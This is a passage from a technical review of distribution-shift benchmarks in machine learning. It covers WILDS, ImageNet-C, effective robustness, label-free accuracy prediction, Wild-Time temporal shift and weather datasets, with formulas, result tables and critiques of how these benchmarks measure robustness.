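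Let $A(R \to T)$ be the accuracy on data $T$ of a model trained on data $R$. The usual drop then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{source} \to \text{source}) - A(\text{source} \to \text{target}) = D + S,$$

$$D = A(\text{source} \to \text{source}) - A(\text{mixed} \to \text{target}),$$

$$S = A(\text{mixed} \to \text{target}) - A(\text{source} \to \text{target}).$$

Here $D$ estimates how much harder the target data are, and $S$ estimates the effect of the shift. The table applies this to the ERM results of Koh and colleagues. It includes RxRx1, in which a model must use microscope images from new experimental batches to identify the genetic treatment that cells received.

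| Test | Source → source | Source → target | Mixed → target | $D$, harder data | $S$, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average | 93.2 | 71.0 | 82.9 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| FMoW, average | 59.7 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1, average | 35.9 | 29.9 | 39.8 | −3.9 | 9.9 |

For FMoW, the mixed training set was the same size as the original, with half its images from before 2013 and half from later. Training on this mix still left about 10 of the 26 points lost in the worst region, so the shift accounts for roughly 16. The mixed model also scored 59.0% on the old images, almost as high as before, so one network can handle both periods.

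On RxRx1, by contrast, the usual comparison understates the effect of the shift. It gives a drop of 6.0 points, while the estimated effect is 9.9 points. The target data are easier than the ID test data because the target data contain fewer cells of a rare type on which the model does badly.

The Camelyon17 figures are the roughest. The mixed model was trained on only one slide from the test hospital, so $S$ is probably too low and $D$ too high. The 93.2% was also measured on patches from the training slides, an easier test than new slides from the same hospitals. Even so, adding that one local slide raised accuracy on the hospital's other nine slides by about 12 points (standard error about 4), a useful result for any hospital that can label a slide of its own.

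WILDS does not always follow its own advice. Its headline figures for Camelyon17 and iWildCam are the usual drops from source to target, and iWildCam has no mixed comparison. Koh and colleagues reason that randomly dividing many cameras should make the two sides equally hard. This is sensible, but random groups can still differ considerably. ERM's average accuracy was 62.7% at the 32 validation cameras and 71.6% at the 48 test cameras, partly because the share of empty pictures differs.

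Koh and colleagues rejected a dataset of police stops in New York. They had trained models on it to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. But training a model specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so the shift had little or no effect ($S$ was about zero in the terms above). The researchers suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

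### Scores since 2021

Koh and colleagues also tested CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO, and none clearly beat ERM on these three datasets. Later scores are much higher on two of the three. WILDS added unlabelled data in version 2.0 but did not change the labelled data or metrics, so the old and new scores come from the same tests.

Wizwand collects published results but is not the official leaderboard, and its entries need checking against the original papers. Its *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* has entries up to July 2024, and its *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* up to August 2023. For FMoW, *Wilds-FMOW* labels its top score "WC Acc", which presumably means worst-region accuracy.

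| Dataset and metric | ERM, Koh and colleagues | Best of CORAL, IRM, GroupDRO | Highest score on Wizwand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 | 95.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 46.0 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 31.7 | 36.8 |

The best Camelyon17 score is above the 93.2% that ERM originally reached on its own training slides, but this doesn't mean that general-purpose methods have solved the problem of new hospitals. In Wizwand's list, ERM with "targeted augmentation", which alters the training images to suit a known shift, scores 92.1%, and the next entry, LISA, scores 77.1%. Koh and colleagues anticipated this and planned two rankings, one that requires methods to start from random weights and bans colour-specific techniques, and another that allows anything. A Camelyon17 score means little unless the reader knows which rules applied. ERM's own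 score varies enough to show this, since Ye and colleagues obtained 94.7% with it.

Larger networks account for much of the progress on iWildCam. Wizwand lists ERM at 33.3 in one rerun and at 41.4 with ViT-L, a large vision transformer. FLYP, the top method, reached 46.0 with a version of ViT-L that takes larger images. This is close to the 47.0 that the original ERM scored at familiar cameras, but a larger network would presumably also do better at those cameras, so the gap between familiar and new cameras may remain.

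Scores on FMoW have improved least. If the label means worst-region accuracy, the gain of 4.5 points is a bit more than a quarter of the 16.3 points that the mixed model gained. Tuning could explain some of the 4.5 points. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a study of iWildCam and FMoW, found that minor changes to the training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. It also found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam, which makes it hard to choose a good model before testing.

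### ImageNet-C and effective robustness

Collecting labelled data from new hospitals is far more expensive than blurring photographs. If robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones, researchers could avoid most of that expense.

The standard artificial test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. They used software to damage the ImageNet validation photographs and kept the original labels. The damage includes noise, blur, JPEG compression, and simulated weather such as fog and snow. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) cites ImageNet-C as evidence that image models are sensitive to such changes. The version in *ODP Bench* applies 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity to 50,000 photographs, which gives 4.75 million test images. Models tested on it normally train on undamaged photographs.

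*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares natural and synthetic shifts by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The paper calls a shift natural if the test uses unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Its natural tests include ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (everyday objects in varied scenes) and video frames.

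They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose that model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B does better on the shifted test, but it also loses 14 points where A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues ask how well a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy would do. From 78 models without any special treatment for robustness, they fit a baseline $\beta$ that turns an ordinary accuracy $x$ into an expected accuracy under the shift. The fit is a straight line after both accuracies are put on a logit scale:

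$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + b.$$

The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy under the shift beyond this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the ordinary accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ the accuracy under the shift. If standard models with 80% and 90% typically scored 68% and 80% on the shifted test, A would have an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4. The measure works only where standard models show accuracy on the line, as they do almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2.

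A useless method can still score well on effective robustness, for instance if it lowers accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test sets, but more on the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, $\tau = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a method changes model $f$ into $f'$. Models trained adversarially, on images with tiny worst-case alterations, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But in a comparison of ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average.

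### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 across the models with a robustness treatment or extra training data. The correlation was −0.05 when they used adversarial attacks instead of corruptions. Several models gained a lot of effective robustness to corruptions and almost none on ImageNet-V2.

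Training on much more data was the main intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. The best such models gained 1 to 2 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. The correlation with corruption scores is also weaker evidence because hardly any model has much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which leaves little variation to predict.

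Training on artificial changes sometimes helps with related natural ones. Koh and colleagues mention that adding blur to training images improved results on naturally blurry photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and DeepAugment, which trains a network on artificially transformed images. According to Taori and colleagues, DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which also alters training images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. A corruption test therefore gives some evidence about a similar natural change, but an average over many corruptions is a poor general measure of robustness.

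This study covers only models from 2020 or earlier. Its natural shifts are not shifts met in use, because unmodified photographs from a new collection differ greatly from a new hospital's slides.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

*ODP Bench* tests ten methods for predicting which of several models will do best on unlabelled data, as a hospital might need to do when choosing a model for its slides. The comparison covers 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, including ImageNet-C and several WILDS datasets. It scores each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them.

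ATC learns a confidence threshold on labelled ID data and counts the test images that score above it. Agreement measures how often models make the same prediction. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether a model's prediction stays the same after small changes to the image. COT compares a model's mix of predicted labels on the test data with the true mix in the validation data.

| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COT | Average of all ten |
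|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| NICO++ | Natural | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| FMoW | Natural | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| iWildCam | Natural | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Camelyon17 | Natural | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. Agreement is the best of the ten methods on CIFAR-10-C but the worst on Camelyon17, where choosing the model it ranks highest would be worse than choosing at random. COT is the best on Camelyon17, possibly because every part of that dataset is half tumour and half normal, so COT can detect a model that predicts too many tumours. In a real hospital with a different share of tumours, COT could lose this advantage.

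Natural shifts were not always harder for these methods than artificial ones, however. NICO++ was among the easiest datasets, and ATC did slightly better on FMoW than on ImageNet-C. The collections of models also differ between datasets, so the averages are hard to compare. Someone choosing a prediction method for hospital slides should still give the result on CIFAR-10-C very little weight.

### Unknown causes and chosen splits

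With natural data, it is hard to tell why a model failed. At a new camera site, the light, angle, vegetation and mix of animals all change together, and researchers can't photograph the same ocelot against a grey background, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with birds. The mixed comparison estimates how much the shift reduces accuracy, but doesn't identify which part of the shift is responsible. Researchers can learn more by intervening on a suspected cause. If altering the stain colours in training closes the gap between hospitals, that is good evidence that staining was the problem. But they must first have a particular cause in mind, and for Africa in FMoW there are several candidates.

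Researchers don't create natural shifts, but they do choose which ones to include in a benchmark. Koh and colleagues excluded datasets from WILDS if ERM lost little performance on them, including driving scenes from different places and several divisions of Amazon and Yelp reviews by user, product category or time. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since a test with no drop leaves nothing to improve. But it means that WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a move to a new setting harms a model, and anyone who cites its drops as typical of deployment overstates the danger.

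Selecting data on which models fail can also distort comparisons between models. ImageNet-A contains only web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these images, while for better models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of that rapid progress reflects how the images were selected. WILDS selects whole datasets rather than single images, so the effect should be milder there, and it evidently did not help CORAL, IRM or GroupDRO overtake ERM on the datasets above.

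## Testing change over time and in the weather

A model may be used for years, while the data it receives drift away from its training data. WILDS tests this with a single jump in FMoW, from images taken before 2013 to images taken from 2016 onwards. A fuller test has to reproduce the order in which data and labels reach the model's operators. Weather raises a similar problem, since a driving model trained on clear days will eventually have to handle fog.

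### What a test over time needs

A fair test of change over time meets four conditions:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Nobody uses later data to train the model, choose its settings or decide when to stop training.
3. A label becomes available only when it would in use. If the task is to predict whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days, nobody knows the answer until 15 days have passed.
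4. The protocol fixes whether and when the model retrains, and on which data. Otherwise a comparison may reward one method for fresher data.

Researchers can easily break the second condition without noticing. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) points out that an earlier method for predicting future models needed labelled data from the future to tune its settings. Pretraining can also break the condition. If a network was pretrained on recent web photographs, its training data included recent hairstyles, even if the researcher then trains its last layer only on portraits from before 1950.

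### A random split that hides the drop

Suppose a bank wants to filter fraudulent messages and has 1,000 labelled messages from each of four years, half of them fraudulent. In years 1 to 3, every fraudulent message mentions a lottery. In year 4, 400 of the 500 fraudulent messages mention a parcel and 100 mention a lottery. In every year, 50 of the 500 honest messages mention a parcel and none mentions a lottery. The filter flags a word if most of the training messages that contain it are fraudulent.

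If the bank shuffles all 4,000 messages and trains on three quarters of them, the training data contain about 300 fraudulent parcel messages and 150 honest ones. The filter learns to flag both words and misclassifies only honest messages about parcels, so it scores 95%. It also scores 95% on the year-4 test messages alone, so breaking the result down by year would not reveal the problem.

If the bank trains on years 1 to 3 instead, all 150 parcel messages in the training data are honest. The filter scores 100% on new messages from those years. In year 4 it passes all 500 honest messages but catches only 100 of the 500 frauds, so its accuracy falls to 60%. The random split hid this 40-point drop because it let the filter learn the new wording in advance.

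Retraining helps, but how much depends on the rule and on how quickly labels arrive. The table covers the case where messages arrive evenly through year 4 and the bank retrains at the end of every month.

| Training data at each update | Labels arrive | Average accuracy in year 4 | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 60.0 | 60 |
| All past messages | After three months | 68.8 | 60 |
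| All past messages | At once | 77.5 | 60 |
| Newest labelled month | After three months | 83.3 | 60 |
| Newest labelled month | At once | 92.1 | 60 |

Retraining on all past messages adapts slowly because the 150 old, legitimate parcel messages outweigh the new fraudulent ones for almost half a year. A test that provides labels immediately would overstate the performance of both retraining rules by about 9 points.

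Real datasets show smaller gaps of the same kind. On flight delays, *Aeolus* (2025) reports that a simple neural network had an AUC of 0.645 with a random split and 0.600 with a split by date. Its accuracy was nearly the same (0.688 and 0.689), so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the difference. In *SEROA* (2026), three classifiers of encrypted network traffic exceeded 90% macro F1 with a random split but fell to roughly 75% with a split by date. Such comparisons can't show that the leak explains the whole gap, because the random test set covers all periods and the dated one covers only the latest, which may be harder.

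### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, the best-known benchmark for change over time, from five datasets with six tasks. They wanted data on which models' accuracy falls substantially and gradually as time passes.

| Task | Input | Label | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | American school portrait | Gender | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
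| MIMIC-Readmission | Codes for diagnoses and treatments | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | The same codes | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| HuffPost | News headline | 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| arXiv | Title of a research paper | 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

The main text of *Wild-Time* gives different years for FMoW-Time, but the published dataset sizes match the years in the table.

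Yao and colleagues test models in two ways. With the fixed split, a model trains once on the earlier years. If $R_t$ is its score in test period $t$, the benchmark reports the average over the test periods and the worst period:

$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}|}\sum_{t} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_t R_t.$$

With the data stream, the model is updated after every period and faces the next $K$ periods, for example ten years on Yearbook and three on HuffPost. If $R_{i,j}$ is the score in period $j$ after training up to period $i$, the two summary scores for $T$ periods are

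$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\min_{i<j\leq i+K} R_{i,j}.$$

The stream is closer to normal practice, but it still supplies all labels for one period before the next begins. Its "worst" score averages the lowest score from each window, so it doesn't show the score in the single worst period. To protect patients' privacy, the MIMIC records give dates only as three-year blocks, so nobody can use them to simulate a label that arrives two weeks late.

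### How large the drop is

The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the published ERM scores for the fixed split average 11.5 points, or 14.6% of the original scores.

Yao and colleagues also trained ERM on data from all periods and tested it on the later ones. This lets us separate the effect of harder data ($D$) from the effect of the shift ($S$), as the mixed comparison did for WILDS. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except for MIMIC-Mortality, which uses AUC.

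| Task | Training years | Later years | Later years, trained on all periods | $D$, harder data | $S$, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 94.57 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 57.80 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 57.18 | 15.8 | −4.2 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.89 | 72.89 | 91.00 | −0.1 | 18.1 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 78.11 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
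| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 52.12 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

On Yearbook, ERM's accuracy fell from 97.99% to 79.50%, but most of the drop disappeared when the network was also trained on later portraits. Yao and colleagues conclude that harder data did not cause the drop on any task. MIMIC-Readmission contradicts this, because the model trained on later records as well did worse than the one trained without them. Something other than the missing years must explain that drop, perhaps noisier outcomes.

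The estimates of $S$ may also be too high. The test set contains every example from the later years, and the description of the mixed experiment doesn't make clear whether the researchers removed those examples from the training data. If they didn't, the network could have memorized many of the answers. Also, ERM's accuracy on Yearbook with the ordinary split is 81.98% in the table for this experiment but 79.50% in the main results. Using the higher figure would reduce $S$ to 12.6 points.

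The split dates make the drops larger than a typical user should expect. For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried splits with between 40% and 80% of the data on the training side, ran ERM on each, and kept the split with the largest gap. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it means the 18.5-point drop on Yearbook comes from a badly timed model.

Wild-Time also left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because performance on it dropped suddenly instead of gradually. The correlation between predicted and true binding strength was 0.357 with the dated split and 0.724 with mixed training. A drug company would care about a sudden drop at least as much as about a gradual one. Because of this selection, Wild-Time, like WILDS, can't show how common such drops are.

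### Did any method beat ERM in 2022?

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including ERM. Four of them train on one period after another, ending with the newest. One of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), also keeps the network's weights close to their earlier values. SWA averages the network's weights from different points in training. The versions of CORAL and GroupDRO marked "T" treat overlapping windows of several years as domains.

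| Task | ERM, average | Best average | ERM, worst period | Best worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 | 84.3 (SWA) | 63.1 | 69.6 (fine-tuning) |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 | 54.1 (ERM) | 46.0 | 46.0 (SWA) |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.3 | 66.4 (EWC) | 59.5 | 64.7 (EWC) |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 72.9 | 78.0 (CORAL-T) | 65.8 | 71.4 (GroupDRO-T) |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 71.2 (mixup) | 68.7 | 69.5 (SWA) |
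| arXiv | 45.9 | 50.4 (EWC) | 44.1 | 48.2 (fine-tuning) |

No method beat ERM on every task, and many of the leads over ERM are small enough to be noise. ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 6.2 points on Yearbook and 9.0 points on MIMIC-Mortality, larger than the best method's lead on each task.

The lead on arXiv is real, since all four methods that train period by period scored more than 50% and ERM's standard deviation was only about 1 point. Subject categories change with research fashions, so it makes sense to give the newest papers more influence. But the same four methods scored only about 44% on FMoW-Time, 10 points below ERM. Whether to favour recent data therefore depends on the dataset, and beating ERM on arXiv is weak evidence that a method will beat it on satellite images.

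The method with the best average score may not have the best score in its worst period. On MIMIC-Mortality, CORAL-T had the best average, but its worst-period score was 64.8, slightly below ERM's.

### Methods and results of 2025 and 2026

The most direct follow-up is negative. Madaan and colleagues ask whether anyone can compute a better model for the future from a series of past models. At time $t$ they have the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_t$ from successive updates, but neither older nor future data. They tested two families of methods. Interpolation takes a weighted average of past weights, or simply shrinks the latest ones,

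$$\tilde\theta = \alpha\,\theta_t, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1,$$

and extrapolation continues the most recent change in the weights,

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

They tested these methods on news text, Yearbook, satellite images and research papers, with language models of up to 770 million parameters. None consistently beat simply continuing to use the latest model. Only shrinking the weights consistently avoided hurting performance. The best $\alpha$ for extrapolation was sometimes negative, which means that moving backwards along the trend worked better than continuing it in those cases.

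Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, report the opposite for a method called LoTiC. It builds on LoRA, a common technique that adapts a large pretrained network by adding a small correction to its weights. LoTiC writes the correction at time $t$ as

$$\Delta W(t) = B\,F_t\,A,$$

where $A$ and $B$ stay fixed and only the small matrix $F_t$ changes. To predict a future model, LoTiC has to continue the path of $F_t$ alone, which involves far fewer numbers than the full set of weights. It ranked first in 14 of 15 settings against ERM and seven other methods, including nine of ten settings with real data.

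The two results don't directly contradict each other, because LoTiC trains on all the periods observed so far, while Madaan and colleagues assume that the old data are gone. Part of Cai and colleagues' evidence also comes from artificial data such as Rotating 2-Moons, two crescent-shaped classes that turn by a regular angle from one period to the next. A method that continues a trend should do well there because the trend does continue, but trends in fashion or news may not. The results on real data are more interesting, but they come from the method's own designers, and we can't tell from a first-place ranking how large the lead was.

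For tabular data, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) reports significant gains over models that ignore time, and finds that earlier methods that feed the date into the network did not achieve comparable ones. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) keeps ERM but changes how much each period counts. In general form, such a method minimizes

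$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\ell\bigl(f(x_{t,i}),y_{t,i}\bigr),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of examples in period $t$. Weights proportional to $n_t$ reproduce ordinary ERM on all past data, a weight of 1 on the last period uses only the newest data, and weights that shrink with age lie in between. The paper derives weights from a model in which the distribution shifts at random, and presents the method as a complement to existing ones.

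Some methods now beat ERM on particular datasets, mostly by making better use of recent data. LoTiC has the strongest claim to a general improvement, but another team needs to confirm it. Tests of a new method should compare it with both ERM trained on all past data and ERM trained only on recent data, since a gain over the first may come only from favoring recent data.

### Steady models and good models

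The choice of network also matters. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained many kinds of network on all data up to a cut-off date, repeated this for successive cut-offs, and tested every version on every period. Entry $M_{ij}$ in their table of results is the score of a model trained up to period $i$ and tested on period $j$. They define decay as the average score in the cut-off period minus the average score in later periods.

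On Yearbook, the two larger convolutional networks reached nearly 92.8% in the period of the cut-off and lost almost 14 points afterwards. Frozen pretrained encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points, and a small network with no built-in knowledge of images lost only 7.1. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the convolutional networks rely on fine details that quickly go out of date, and advise considering the time between updates when choosing a network.

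Low decay alone, however, is a poor guide for choosing a model. The small network fell from 69.3% to 62.3%, while the convolutional networks still averaged about 79% on later years, so someone who chose by decay would have picked a model 17 points worse. On Amazon reviews, the recurrent networks' error grew the most but still averaged slightly less than that of the steadier network that ignores word order. Holzinger and Colletti do find that the ranking can reverse for the most distant years.

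How well a model held up over time also depended on the task. Of the models in the study, the language model DeBERTa-v3 decayed least on Amazon reviews but was one of the two that decayed most on research papers. The Yearbook results for frozen encoders should also be read with caution, because encoders pretrained on modern photographs can draw on information that was not available at the cut-off.

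### Measuring how long a model lasts

A falling score may reflect an outdated model or harder data. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, try to separate these by comparing the old model with one trained in the test period. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy in period $\tau$ of a model trained in period $t$, their basic measure is

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

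with values above 1 set to 1. If a model from 1970 scores 72% on portraits from 1990 and a model trained on 1990 scores 80%, the ratio is 0.9. They build three scores on this idea:

- The temporal adaptation score divides the old model's average accuracy over the next $n$ periods by the average accuracy of models trained in those periods.
- The stability horizon is the largest number of periods $h$ for which $g(t,t+h)$ is still at least a chosen threshold $\delta$.
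- The drift horizon is the first period in which accumulated changes in accuracy exceed a chosen limit.

Unlike an average, these scores indicate when to retrain a model, but their definitions have gaps. By the stability horizon, a model counts as reliable up to its last good period, even if it failed before then. The drift horizon uses raw accuracy rather than the ratio, so either harder data or an improvement in accuracy can trigger it.

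The results also depend on the thresholds. On FMoW-Time, Iovine and colleagues set $\delta = 0.6$, which tolerates a 40% loss relative to a fresh model, and found an average stability horizon of 5.1 years. They reported an average drift horizon of 6.4 years, but in eight of the ten cases drift never crossed the limit within the six years they could observe, and they recorded each of these as 7. The 6.4 average therefore reflects the length of the data more than the onset of drift.

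They suspect that later Yearbook portraits are inherently harder to classify, because the two classes overlap more in later decades in a two-dimensional plot of image features. The mixed experiment in *Wild-Time* is evidence against this. A network trained on all periods reached 94.57% on the later portraits, so inherent difficulty seems to explain at most a few points of the drop, unless that network had seen the test images.

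### Three ways to test bad weather

Weather benchmarks differ mainly in how the bad weather gets into the picture.

| Design | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated weather on clear photographs | Cityscapes with added fog or snow | The scene and its labels stay the same | The effect may not behave like real weather |
| Rendered scenes | SHIFT | Researchers control weather, light and traffic | The whole scene is artificial |
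| Recorded bad weather | ACDC, BDD100K | The weather is real | Place, traffic and season may change too |

Cityscapes contains street photographs from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and its altered version applies the same types of corruption as ImageNet-C. SHIFT consists of simulated driving scenes in which cloud, rain, fog and daylight can change gradually within a sequence. BDD100K contains real driving videos tagged by weather and time of day.

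ACDC, by Sakaridis and colleagues, pairs street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow with clear daytime views of roughly the same places. This is the closest a recorded dataset comes to the experiment in which researchers put the same bird on two backgrounds. If a model fails on a foggy street but succeeds on the clear view of it, the building style or the camera is unlikely to be the cause, though the two images still differ in their cars and pedestrians.

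### Does simulated weather predict recorded weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the first design with the third. Their task was semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The usual score for one class is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

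where $TP$ counts the pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, $FP$ those it wrongly assigns to it and $FN$ those it misses. The mean over all classes is the mIoU.

They measured the mIoU of models trained on Cityscapes, both on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at medium severity, then calculated the correlation between the two scores across models. The last column below shows the square of this correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score explained by a linear fit to the other.

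| Artificial damage | Recorded condition | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.58 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.75 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.46 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 0.12 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 | 0.07 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers can rely on artificially damaged photographs instead of photographing real conditions. Their results support this for snow, even though artificial snow looks quite different from real snow to a person. For fog and night, which matter a great deal for self-driving cars, the matching simulation predicts real results poorly. Artificial frost, a picture of frost laid over the photograph, predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did. But researchers would have had no reason to choose frost based on its name, and with 15 kinds of damage to try, some will predict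 well by luck.

The overall correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. A better network tends to score higher on every test, which alone produces a positive correlation. Taori and colleagues removed this effect by measuring effective robustness and found only a weak correlation, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. A correlation also reflects the order of the models rather than how far their scores drop, so it would still be perfect if every model lost 5 points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog.

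*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison in a larger benchmark and again finds a very strong correlation. It uses the same two test sets, so it doesn't show that the result holds for other cities or cameras.

Neither comparison settles whether *training* on simulated fog helps in real fog. That would take two copies of one network, one trained with added fog ($f_{\text{sim}}$) and one without ($f_{\text{plain}}$), tested on ACDC's foggy images and their clear partners. The gain specific to fog is

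$$\bigl[A_{\text{fog}}(f_{\text{sim}}) - A_{\text{fog}}(f_{\text{plain}})\bigr] - \bigl[A_{\text{clear}}(f_{\text{sim}}) - A_{\text{clear}}(f_{\text{plain}})\bigr],$$

where $A$ is the score on each set. The second bracket removes any general improvement, such as the benefit of more varied training images. A paper that claims its simulated weather prepares a model for real weather should report this number.

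### Weather as data

The Shifts weather-prediction dataset uses meteorological measurements instead of images. It contains 10 million records from September 2018 to September 2019, each with 123 measurements. The tasks are to predict the temperature or one of nine precipitation levels, and the records are split by both date and climate type.

Yao and colleagues considered including the precipitation task in Wild-Time. They ignored the climate types, trained on the earlier months and tested on the later ones. ERM scored 46.08%, compared with 47.56% when trained on all months, and they dropped the dataset because the gap was so small. Their result suggests that the passage of months alone lowers performance only slightly on this task. A model may lose far more when it moves to another climate, but that loss can't be measured with their version of the data.

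### What one held-out set leaves out

A year of weather data contains each season once, so it can't show what happens when winter returns. Recurring change matters because it can reverse the ranking of retraining rules. In the bank example, training on the newest month alone worked best. But once the fraudsters stopped mentioning the lottery, that filter would no longer be trained on lottery messages and would miss the next wave of them. A filter trained on all past messages might do better in a test where old wordings return, even though it does worse when the wording changes only once. Yearbook also shows that real change doesn't run in one direction. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models trained on portraits up to 1970 did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

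Conditions in combination can also lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that a model scores 80% on clear days, 70% on rainy days and 60% on clear nights. If the two losses added up, it would score 50% on rainy nights. But it might score only 35%, for instance because wet roads reflect headlights, and separate tests of rain and darkness would miss the extra 15-point loss. A benchmark therefore needs enough images of combined conditions to measure accuracy on them.

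When inputs change with time or weather, class frequencies usually change too. They changed over time in all the Wild-Time classification datasets, and a snowy street has fewer cyclists. If a model is right on 90% of a common class and 50% of a rare one, and the rare class grows from 10% to 40% of the data, overall accuracy falls from 86% to 74% even though accuracy on each class is unchanged. Reporting accuracy for each class separates this effect from a real decline in performance. Entirely new classes are harder to handle, and the HuffPost dataset excludes them by including only the 11 of 41 news categories that appear in every year.

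An average over time can hide a period in which the model performs much worse. On Yearbook, ERM averaged 79.5% but scored 63.1% in its worst year. Chance explains part of this gap. Yearbook has about 500 test portraits per year, so at 80% accuracy each yearly score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the lowest of 43 such scores would be about 4 points below the average even if nothing changed between years. The remaining 12 points or so are too many to be due to chance. A report of the worst period should therefore include the number of test examples in it, and a plot of all periods would show how long the drop lasted.

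## What a method may see before the test

In a fair test of shift over time, nobody may use later data to train or tune the model. Tests on new hospitals, backgrounds or styles need a similar rule. Even a realistic dataset gives a misleading score if a method uses information about the test data that its users would not have. That information can come from validation data, unlabelled test images or pretrained weights.

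### Validation data with group labels

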